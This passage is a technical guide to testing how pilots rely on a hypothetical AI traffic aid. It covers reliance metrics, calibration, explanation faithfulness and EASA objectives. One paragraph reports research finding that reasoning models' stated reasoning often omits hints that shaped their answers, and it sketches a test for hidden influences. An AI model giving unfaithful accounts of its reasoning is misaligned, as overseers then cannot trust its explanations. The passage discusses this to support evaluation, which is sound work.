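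An aid can also change how much information pilots gather for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person who receives AI advice and then decides whether gathering more information is worth the effort, and it shows that the advice can make this person's decisions worse. Suppose a pilot who thinks a conflict is as likely as not looks carefully and reaches the right answer 97% of the time. If the aid's output makes the pilot 90% certain, looking may no longer seem worth the effort, and the pilot who stops looking is right only 90% of the time. A score that assumes pilots look outside just as much with the aid as without it would miss this loss, so testers should record how much pilots looked outside with the aid on and off.

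### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a poor score. People may be unable to tell right outputs from wrong ones, or they may be too ready or too reluctant to reject outputs in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people checking AI-assisted work.

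For the invented aid, a "hit" is rejecting a wrong output, and a "false alarm" is rejecting a right one. (This kind of false alarm is the pilot's error, whereas a false warning is the aid's.) Let H be the share of wrong outputs that pilots reject, F the share of right outputs that they reject, and z the function that converts a proportion into units on the standard normal curve. Then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

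Bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that pilots reject right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means that they are reluctant to reject.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots in clear air | 20% | 15% | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Pilots in haze | 25% | 17% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| A pilot who relies only when the supporting cue is present | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |

The pilots could barely tell the aid's errors from its right outputs in either condition. Their bias also hardly changed between clear air and haze, although it should have changed a great deal. If right decisions cost nothing, the best policy is to reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one, where:

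β = (right outputs / wrong outputs) × (B / A)

For the invented aid, β is 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1, in clear air and 1.5 × 1/9, or about 0.17, in haze. If the two distributions are normal with equal spread, as is usually assumed, the best bias is ln(β)/d′. At the pilots' low sensitivity, this is about 3.6 in clear air, where they should reject almost nothing, and about −6.1 in haze, where they should reject almost everything. These policies match those derived from the cost threshold. With better sensitivity, both values would be closer to zero, because pilots could rely more on their judgment of each output.

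The two scores suggest different remedies. Pilots can correct a poor bias by learning that the aid does badly in haze. Telling them to be more careful will not correct poor sensitivity, because they need something in the cockpit that helps them tell a bad output from a good one.

Small samples make d′ unstable. If a pilot rejects none or all of the wrong outputs, z is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5/11. Applying it to the clear-air results raises d′ from 0.21 to 0.29, the same as in haze, which removes the apparent difference between the conditions. Ten wrong outputs are too few to support the comparison.

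### What the pilot would have decided alone

The four-cell table does not show whether the aid changed anyone's mind. A pilot who follows a false warning may have already mistaken a cloud for an aircraft. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for a decision before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They score only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, using two ratios:

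- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first decision.

Suppose testers repeat the invented trial in a simulator. They pause each encounter to ask for the pilot's own judgement before showing the aid's output, and they get the same totals as in flight.

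| Condition | Aid's output | Pilot's first judgement | Encounters | Pilot followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Right | Right | 150 | 150 |
| Clear air | Right | Wrong | 40 | 12 |
| Clear air | Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 |
| Clear air | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Haze | Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Haze | Right | Wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Haze | Wrong | Right | 24 | 14 |
| Haze | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 16 |

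Relative AI reliance is 12/40, or 30%, in clear air and 10/20, or 50%, in haze. So pilots were less willing to let the aid correct them in clear air, where it was much more reliable. Relative self-reliance is 2/5, or 40%, in clear air and 10/24, or 42%, in haze. Pilots relied on 38 wrong outputs. In 17 of these cases they gave up a correct judgement to follow the aid, and in the other 21 they had already made the same mistake.

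In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who received plain advice had a relative self-reliance of about 72% but a relative AI reliance of only 30%, so they mostly kept their first answers, whether those were right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 100% on both ratios, because some AI errors are random and people have no way to recognise them.

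The scoring method affects what counts as an error. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used final outcomes alone, ten used Schemmer's approach, and two used a scheme based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. When pilot and aid are both wrong from the start, the outcome method scores the case as over-reliance, Schemmer's method leaves it out, and the influence-based scheme classes it as "detrimental reliance". Over-reliance rates are therefore hard to compare between test reports that do not state their scoring method. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so typical scores in this literature are a poor guide to what pilots should achieve.

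The two ratios need more data than the four-cell table. In the invented trial, only five clear-air encounters combined a wrong system output with a correct first judgement by the pilot. At least 15 of the 20 pilots therefore have no relative self-reliance score in clear air, because the formula gives 0/0. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) assigns such people a score of 50%. If the five cases came from five different pilots, that rule would give an average of (15 × 50 + 5 × 40) / 20 = 47.5%, most of which would come from the assigned scores. It is better to report two successes out of five cases and the number of pilots who contributed those cases.

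Asking pilots for a first judgement also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and many real decisions lack that step. A pilot in traffic, for example, cannot pause to make a judgement before looking at a warning. Testers can use the method in a simulator to find out whether the aid misleads pilots or merely fails to correct them, and use the four-cell table for the flights.

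### Too much reliance or reliance on the wrong occasions

In the invented results, pilots using the aid made the right decision in 224 of 300 encounters, relying on 212 right outputs and rejecting 12 wrong ones. Following the aid every time would have given 250 right decisions, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But they also accepted 76% of its errors, which suggests that they relied on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this apparent contradiction in published experiments and resolves it by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

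Their measure of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The invented trial has 89 disagreements, and pilots followed the aid in 39 of them, or 44%. Scoring one point for each right decision, the rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. **Baseline.** Always following the aid scores 250, and always keeping the first judgement scores 219. The baseline is the better of the two, 250.
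2. **Benchmark.** A rational decision-maker who knows the condition follows the aid in clear air (190 right) and the pilot's judgement in haze (64 right), which scores 254. This means siding with the aid in 45 disagreements.
3. **Benchmark at the pilots' own level of reliance.** If the rational decision-maker may side with the aid in only 39 disagreements, all 39 should be in clear air. The expected score is 249.3.
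4. **Losses.** The pilots scored 224, which is 30 below the benchmark. Relying on the aid too seldom accounts for 254 − 249.3 = 4.7 points, the *reliance loss*. The remaining 249.3 − 224 = 25.3 points are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with the aid on the wrong occasions.

The pilots sided with the aid almost as often as they should have, but 24 of the 39 times they did so were in haze. Raising or lowering their general trust in the aid could recover fewer than five of the 30 points.

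To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline. That gap is only four points here, so the losses become 1.2 and 6.3, and such large multiples are hard to interpret. But the small gap does show that even ideal pilots who knew only the condition would add little to an aid that is right 83% of the time. Guo and colleagues found the same problem when they reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that the experiment could hardly show a benefit from combining them. In another experiment, on law-school admission questions, the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. People did rely on the AI too often, but this hurt their performance much less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions did.

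To see which disagreements matter, testers can replace points with penalties. In clear air, siding with the invented aid in all 45 disagreements would bring a penalty of 5 × 9 = 45, and siding with the pilot would bring 40. These totals are close, so neither choice is a serious mistake. In haze, siding with the aid in all 44 disagreements would bring a penalty of 24 × 9 = 216, and siding with the pilot would bring only 20. Ordinary error rates give mistakes in both groups the same weight.

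The benchmark depends on how finely testers describe the information available to pilots. If they treat every encounter as unique, the rational decision-maker will appear to know every answer, and the pilots' losses will look very large. Guo and colleagues guard against this by grouping similar cases and checking the groups on data held back from the calculation. With 300 encounters, testers can reasonably use a few groups chosen in advance, such as condition and whether a controller has called the traffic. To estimate the uncertainty, testers should resample pilots at random, keeping each pilot's encounters together, and repeat the calculation on each resample, because one pilot's encounters are not independent.

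*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends this approach by measuring how much of the available information each party's decisions capture. In one experiment, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the possible value, while people's decisions captured 15% without the AI's help and only 30% with it. The people and the AI also used different cues, but seeing the AI's prediction did not lead people to combine them. For a traffic aid, the same analysis could show which cues pilots ignore once a warning appears.

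### Comparing the team with either alone

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Reliance on the hypothetical aid doesn't meet that standard in either condition.

| Condition | Pilots alone | Aid alone | Pilots with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 77.5% | 95% | 82% |
| Haze | 64% | 60% | 60% |
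| Both together | 73% | 83.3% | 74.7% |

The aid helps pilots in clear air and makes them worse in haze, although the combined figures suggest a slight benefit. In clear air, the pilots could not have equalled the aid however well they chose which outputs to reject. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a person who follows less than 2a − 100% of an AI's recommendations, where a is its accuracy in per cent, must do worse than the AI alone. For an aid that is right 95% of the time, that minimum is 90%, and the pilots relied on only 85% of its outputs.

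Requiring pilots with the aid to beat both the pilot alone and the aid alone is too strict as a general standard. If pilots have no useful information of their own in clear air, the best they can do is follow the aid every time, so they tie with it at 95% and fail the test. A fairer test compares their score with the best score their information allows, which Guo's benchmark provides. Beating the pilot alone is still a sensible minimum, because an aid that doesn't improve the pilot's score is worth having only if it saves effort.

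Pilots' first judgements in the simulator may be a poor measure of how they perform alone, because pilots who know that the aid's answer is coming may put little effort into them. A separate session without the aid avoids this problem, but it must include haze as well as clear air. Relative performance can also change unexpectedly between settings. In Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield simulation, enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines constant greatly changed how some human-AI arrangements performed relative to others.

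### Comparing what pilots believe with reliability

All these scores measure behaviour, which is a poor substitute for asking pilots what they believe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which questionnaire scores for trust correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so they accounted for only 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

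Questionnaire scores are not on the same scale as reliability. de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a plot of perceived against actual trustworthiness, with over-trust above the line and under-trust below. Ding and colleagues subtract an estimate of trustworthiness from an estimate of trust, and count the match as good if the difference falls within a chosen margin. Both methods make sense only if equal numbers on the two scales mean the same thing.

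Converting a questionnaire rating to a percentage does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the conversion method. A 4 out of 7 becomes 57% if testers divide by 7, but 50% if they treat it as the midpoint of a scale that starts at 1. For the invented aid in haze, testers would score 57% as a good match and 50% as too little trust.

Testers can avoid the conversion by checking whether ratings change when reliability does. De Visser and colleagues describe a study in which people supervised four drones whose software identified objects in images. In one version, one drone's software was right 70% of the time and the others were always right. People who received performance information trusted the faulty drone much less, which is good resolution. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than people who had four perfect drones. A single rating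 for the whole system would have hidden both results. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises much of the research for relying on a single rating, and notes that studies often can't be compared because they measure calibration differently.

Pilots' numerical estimates can be compared directly with reliability because both use the same scale. Suppose the 20 pilots expect, on average, 18.4 of the invented aid's next 20 outputs to be right in clear air and 15.2 in haze, or 92% and 76%. The aid's reliability is 95% in clear air and 60% in haze, so the calibration errors are −3 and +16 percentage points. Reliability differs by 35 points between the conditions and the estimates by 16, so resolution is 16/35, or 0.46. A pilot with blind faith, who gives the same estimate in both conditions, would score 0, and one whose estimates fully tracked the change would score 1. Testers should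 also report the spread between pilots, since ten who say 56% and ten who say 96% have the same average as 20 who say 76%.

The pilots' average estimate for haze, 76%, is too high but still well below the 90% threshold at which relying on the system becomes worthwhile. A pilot who believed that estimate and accepted how the testers weighed the consequences should have rejected every unsupported output. The pilots relied on 80% of them, so correcting their belief about haze might not be enough. They may consider a wrong turn less serious than the testers do, they may have been too busy to check, or they may be matching how often they rely on the system to how reliable they think it is, as Bliss's students did.

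People may also judge probabilities better than they act on them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and found that participants did better when giving a probability than when making a yes-or-no decision. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people's confidence in their judgements about moving dots predicted their accuracy, but they did not combine those judgements with advice as well as they could have. Pilots may likewise have a fair idea of when they or the aid are likely to be wrong, but still need help turning it into a decision.

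## Testing explanations and confidence displays

Developers usually offer an explanation or a confidence display to help pilots tell a system's good outputs from its bad ones. An explanation gives reasons for a learned system's output, and a confidence display shows how likely the output is to be right.

An explanation has to pass two tests, one for faithfulness and one for usefulness. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects what actually produced the output, and testers can measure it on the model without pilots. Usefulness is how well the explanation helps pilots rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and measuring it takes an experiment with pilots. Passing one test is little evidence of passing the other. For example, a printout of every calculation in a neural network would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help pilots in a cockpit. A clear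 but false explanation might still convince them.

### How explanations can be plausible and false

Heat maps colour an image according to how much each part influenced the output. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, works from a late layer of the network and gives a smoother, coarser map. Testers know where an aircraft is in the image but not what evidence the network used, so they can't tell whether a map is faithful by checking that it highlights the aircraft. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can cover the target without being faithful, and that a map highlighting the area beside the target can be faithful if the model relies on the surroundings. If the invented traffic aid gives a warning and the map highlights another aircraft, a pilot will naturally conclude that the aid recognised the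 aircraft, even though the map doesn't establish this.

Coarse maps may also fail to separate a small target from its background. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each map cell covered 16 × 16 pixels, which was too coarse to separate the fingers of a hand. On a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan would be about 13 pixels wide at a distance of three kilometres. A cell of that size could contain both the aircraft and the edge of a cloud.

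Feature attributions give each input a number for its contribution. Shapley values, the best-known kind, come from a rule for dividing a payment among the members of a team. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each one arrives. Suppose three parts of an image affect the invented aid's score for "traffic":

| Visible parts | Score |
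|---|---|
| None, or the horizon alone | 0.1 |
| Wing alone, tail alone, or both | 0.6 |
| Horizon with the wing, the tail or both | 0.9 |

The Shapley values are 0.3 for the wing, 0.3 for the tail and 0.2 for the horizon. They add up to 0.8, which is the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with nothing visible. If cloud hid the wing, the aid's score would stay at 0.9, because the tail is enough without it. A pilot who saw these values would probably expect the score to fall.

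Simpler stand-in models imitate the learned system in a form people can read, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum. Some imitate it across all inputs and others only near one input. Developers often defend a stand-in by reporting how often it agrees with the original, but this is a weak test when the original is usually right. A stand-in that always gave the correct answer would agree with the invented aid in 95% of clear-air encounters and reproduce none of its errors.

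Language models can explain their answers in fluent sentences, which makes their explanations the easiest to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so the stated reasoning usually left out something that had influenced the answer.

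Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages don't describe current models. The method still works on any model whose inputs testers can edit. For a language model that advises on diversions, testers could run the same cases with and without a line saying that the airline prefers Hanover. If the line changes the recommendation but the stated reasons mention only weather and runway length, the explanation is unfaithful.

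### Randomisation tests

Developers once judged heat maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed why that is unsafe. The researchers replaced the learned weights in trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

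They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model or training data. Another method, Integrated Gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

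These tests can rule out a method but can't validate one, because a map that changes along with the network may still misrepresent it. Their results also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, so the researchers had a good idea of what the map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the randomisation tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, the kind a camera-based traffic aid would probably use.

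A test team could apply the two-object idea by training a copy of the invented aid on images in which a painted marker, rather than the aircraft, determines the label, then checking whether the map highlights the marker. If the map highlights the aircraft anyway, the team should not use that mapping method on the real aid.

### Measuring faithfulness now

Most current tests change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels in the order that a heat map ranks them and track how the model's score falls. The sign-language study ran this test on 200 images, removing pixels by blurring them. The predicted sign's probability averaged 0.081 over the test when the researchers blurred pixels in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 when they blurred them in random order.

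The study treats this as confirmation that the map shows the evidence the network used, but random deletion is a weak control. Most of a picture is background, so any map that covers the hand would do better than random deletion. For the invented aid, a harder control is a plain box around the other aircraft. If deleting the map's pixels lowers the score no faster than deleting random pixels inside the box, the map shows the network's evidence no better than the box does.

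The results also depend on choices that have little to do with the explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, includes among these how large a patch to remove, what to put in its place, and whether to track the score for the predicted class or the correct one. A black square in the sky is unlike anything in the aid's training data, so the score might fall because of the square rather than what it covers. Testers should run the test with at least two kinds of replacement, such as blur and a patch of neighbouring sky.

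Even well-run tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two common criteria are *comprehensiveness*, the fall in score when testers remove the highlighted parts, and *sufficiency*, the fall in score when they keep only those parts. High comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score both count as faithful. In the invented example, one explanation highlights the wing and another the horizon:

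| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Horizon | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The horizon scores higher on comprehensiveness and the wing scores higher on sufficiency. Both results are valid because the criteria measure different things. If pilots will use the explanation to judge whether the aid would still warn them without some part of the scene, comprehensiveness is the better guide. A programme that reports a single "faithfulness score" should therefore state what the score measures. Some scores are nearly worthless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks only whether the attributions add up to the change in output, which some methods guarantee by construction.

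An explanation can also identify the inputs that matter but misstate how they affect the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, by altering 116 internal features of a learned model and comparing the effects with SHAP's estimates. SHAP's estimates of importance correlated only modestly with the measured effects, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. Its estimates of whether a feature pushed the output up or down were not reliably better or worse than chance. An explanation would be of little use to a pilot if it named glare as the main factor but couldn't establish whether glare made a warning more or less likely.

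### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

An agent that learned to fly by reinforcement learning is harder to explain than a camera aid, because it was trained to choose actions partly for their later results. An attribution might show that the range to another aircraft affected a turn, without showing that the agent turned because turning in similar situations during training had led to a higher total reward.

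One way to explain a recommendation is to split its expected reward into parts. Suppose developers train a version of the invented aid by reinforcement learning to recommend turns. Its expected reward is 5 for a left turn (8 for separation and −3 for the detour) and 4 for a right turn (6 and −2). A pilot can see that the aid recommends left because the predicted gain in separation outweighs the longer detour. The explanation is faithful if these numbers determine the choice, but the predictions may still be wrong. If the other aircraft in the training simulator never turned, the predicted separation might not occur in real traffic. Testers can fly both turns in a better simulator and compare the resulting separation with the prediction.

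Much of the published work on explaining AI agents uses games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed the use of heat maps to explain game-playing agents and found that people often drew untestable conclusions from them. They proposed changing the game, for instance by moving an object that the map highlights, to see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Flight testers can do the same in simulation by changing another aircraft's position or speed.

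The Alan Turing Institute's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that learned to manage aircraft in a digital model of London's en-route control centre, which draws on data from more than 20 million flights. Controllers usually have longer to read an explanation than a pilot in a dogfight, so explanations that help controllers may not help pilots.

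Javorsek's slides present the range from rule-based autopilots to end-to-end learning as a trade-off between novelty and explainability. Hybrids, which Javorsek calls the "best of both worlds", fall between the two. They use rules to choose among tactics and learned components to work out the details.

The slides give no data for this trade-off, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always holds. A chess program that searches ahead can find a move no grandmaster expected and also display the line of play that justifies it. Large sets of rules can be hard to follow too, and according to the slides, adding states to an expert system increases the design and test burden exponentially. On the related question of accuracy, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that interpretable models often do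 as well as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities. Range, speed and altitude fit that description, unlike raw camera images.

Hybrid systems may also explain less than they appear to. The rules can explain why the system chose to attack from behind, but not why the learned component pulled up late during the attack. If pilots need to judge the manoeuvre, testers should evaluate an explanation of the manoeuvre.

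### When explanations change reliance

Explaining an AI's advice can make people accept more of it, including advice that is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument. The AI's help improved people's performance, but explanations did not improve it further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

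Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) obtained a different result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation was a highlighted route, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with no explanation. Explanations that were harder to use helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

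The difference is probably how much work it takes to check the AI's answer. A person can follow a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. Highlighted words in a review are evidence for the AI's answer, but the person still has to read the review to find out whether the answer is wrong. *Beyond Recommendations*, the study of pilots' diversion decisions, questions how often real tasks resemble the maze.

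An explanation can sometimes help a pilot check whether a traffic warning is correct. If a traffic-detection aid shows an enlarged picture of the object that triggered the warning, the pilot may see at once that it is the edge of a cloud. A heat map over the whole scene is less likely to help, because the pilot still has to work out what is under the coloured patch.

The diversion study also shows a limit of truthful explanations. The aid's table marked an airport yellow when it barely met a criterion and red when it failed one. The colours reflected the criteria the aid used reasonably well, but they did not prompt most of the pilots who over-relied on its Hanover recommendation to think about the traffic, which it left out. No group received recommendations without colours, so the study can't show whether the colours reduced or increased over-reliance.

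In *Beyond Recommendations*, only three of the 32 pilots asked why the aid had recommended an airport, which is the question most explanation methods try to answer. Four asked how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. A label reading "excludes traffic" might therefore have been more useful than a detailed account of the scoring formula, though nobody tested such a label.

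Some pilots learned about the aid by adjusting its criteria and seeing how the ranking changed. One tried to get the aid to recommend his preferred airport, and when he couldn't, he reconsidered his decision. Adjusting the criteria this way is also a form of explanation, and testers can log it as evidence that a pilot examined the advice before accepting it.

### The icing experiments

The most direct aviation evidence on confidence displays comes from simulated icing. Ice on the wing or the tailplane can cause a stall, but the correct recoveries can be nearly opposite, so an aid that misidentifies which one is iced can lead a pilot to make the stall worse.

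In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice better. Pilots given inaccurate information performed worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

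McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether confidence information could reduce this harm. The aid was based on a neural network, so the experiment is unusually relevant for its age. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw the aid's continually updated confidence in its own ability. Slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a display that showed both the current confidence level and its trend over time.

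Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This matters because pilots often have to act before knowing whether the aid is right. A confidence display can help by making them readier to change their response, even if it doesn't improve their first decision.

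The experiment is good evidence that showing the system's confidence in each case can improve both trust and behaviour. The result depends on how informative the figures were, so other confidence displays may not have the same effect. The experiment also does not show that the display must always be visible. The NDIA slides also summarise later research by Okamura and Yamada (2020), who recommend giving people a cue only when their trust appears to need correcting. This is worth testing in a cockpit that already has too many displays.

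### Checking that displayed confidence is accurate

A confidence display is calibrated if its percentages match how often its outputs are right, so that outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Neural networks do not produce calibrated figures automatically. Their raw scores often look like probabilities but are too high, particularly in conditions that were rare in training.

To check a display, testers group the outputs by displayed confidence and compare each group with the share that turned out to be right. Suppose the invented aid displays one of three confidence levels in each of the 1,100 encounters that testers used to establish its reliability:

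| Displayed confidence | Right in clear air | Right in haze | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 873 of 900 (97%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 901 of 940 (96%) |
| 80% | 64 of 80 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 88 of 120 (73%) |
| 60% | 13 of 20 (65%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |

A common summary is the expected calibration error. It averages the gap between displayed confidence and actual accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

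ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in group k and N is the total. The error is 1.7 percentage points for all encounters together, 1.9 points in clear air, and 22 points in haze. The developers could truthfully advertise the 1.7-point error, but the display would still badly mislead pilots in haze, when they most need it.

With the penalties used earlier, 9 for relying on a wrong output and 1 for rejecting a right one, a pilot who believes a display of 95% should rely on the aid. In those 40 haze encounters, relying on it brings a penalty of 12 × 9 = 108, whereas rejecting all 40 outputs would bring only 28. The pilot's trust matches the displayed confidence, so the extra penalty comes from the display's inaccuracy.

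Forty encounters are enough to reveal this problem. The 95% confidence interval for 28 out of 40 is about 55% to 82%, well below the displayed figure. Testers should widen the interval if the encounters came from only a few sorties.

Developers can often correct overconfidence by using data kept out of training to rescale the network's scores. But a single correction for all conditions would leave most of the error in haze uncorrected, because the confidence figures in clear air need almost no change. The aid would have to detect haze and then either apply a separate correction or hide the confidence figure. Testers must then check the result on new encounters, and again after any retraining.

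To be useful, a display must be well calibrated and also give higher figures to right outputs than to wrong ones within the same condition. If the aid always displayed 95% in clear air and 60% in haze, it would be perfectly calibrated in both conditions, but pilots could learn just as much by looking at the weather. In the invented haze results, outputs marked 95% were right more often than those marked 60%, so the ranking contains some information even though the percentages are wrong.

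Calibration checks on warnings will not find missed aircraft, because a missed aircraft produces no warning to attach a confidence figure to. A display like the icing one, showing how well the camera can currently see, would warn pilots not to rely on the absence of warnings. Testers should check this display against missed traffic as well as false warnings.

### Time pressure

An explanation that takes ten seconds to read is useless to a pilot who has five seconds to decide. Suppose the invented aid detects another aircraft three kilometres ahead, and the two aircraft are closing at 300 metres per second, so they will meet in ten seconds. If the pilot's aircraft needs five seconds to turn clear, the pilot has five seconds to decide, but reading the whole explanation would take until the aircraft meet. The pilot also can't look outside while reading.

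Testers should measure reading time in the simulator under normal workload, not at a desk, and should plan for slow readers. If the median is two seconds but one pilot in ten needs six seconds, the explanation fails for that tenth. Eye tracking can show whether pilots look at the explanation before acting, and when they look at it.

Pilots have more time to decide about diversions, and support can help them decide faster. After the simulated engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the plain table, although the 95% interval just included zero. Those who had also received hints throughout the flight decided 119 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, where time was shortest, recommendations alone did not significantly reduce decision time. Pilots with both hints and recommendations were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations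 alone, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

*Beyond Recommendations* attributes the difference to preparation. Pilots who had followed the hints in normal flight often already had a plan, and the recommendation only confirmed it. Pilots who first saw the aid's output during the emergency had to check it from scratch. When decisions must be made quickly, it may therefore be best to explain the system beforehand, in training or during a quiet part of the flight.

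### EASA's explainability objectives

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper separates explanations for developers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for pilots, controllers and other users. The objectives most relevant to a trust trial are:

| Objectives | What the applicant should do | What testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | Calibration in each condition |
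| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits | Whether the monitor catches haze and other difficult conditions |
| EXP-10 to EXP-12 | Identify where explanations are needed, and make them clear and relevant | Whether pilots can use them to judge the output |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Suit the level of detail to the task, situation and user, and let users adjust it where customisation is available | Reading time and errors at each level |
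| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Define when explanations appear, and offer more on request | Whether they arrive before the pilot must act |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Faithfulness |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Train users to handle the monitor's outputs, and alert them to unsafe conditions in time | Pilots' responses to a low-confidence alert |

EASA expects explanations to suit the situation. It sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical, and it treats knowledge from training as a "latent" explanation that pilots can use later.

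Whether a system needs operational explanations depends on its level. EASA lists enhanced visual traffic detection under Level 1A, which needs no new explanation mechanisms beyond existing human factors rules. The hypothetical camera aid would probably be Level 1A, while a diversion adviser would be Level 1B and would need operational explanations. Requiring no new explanation mechanisms seems too lenient for a camera aid that misses aircraft in haze, although testers can still use the objectives on confidence and monitoring.

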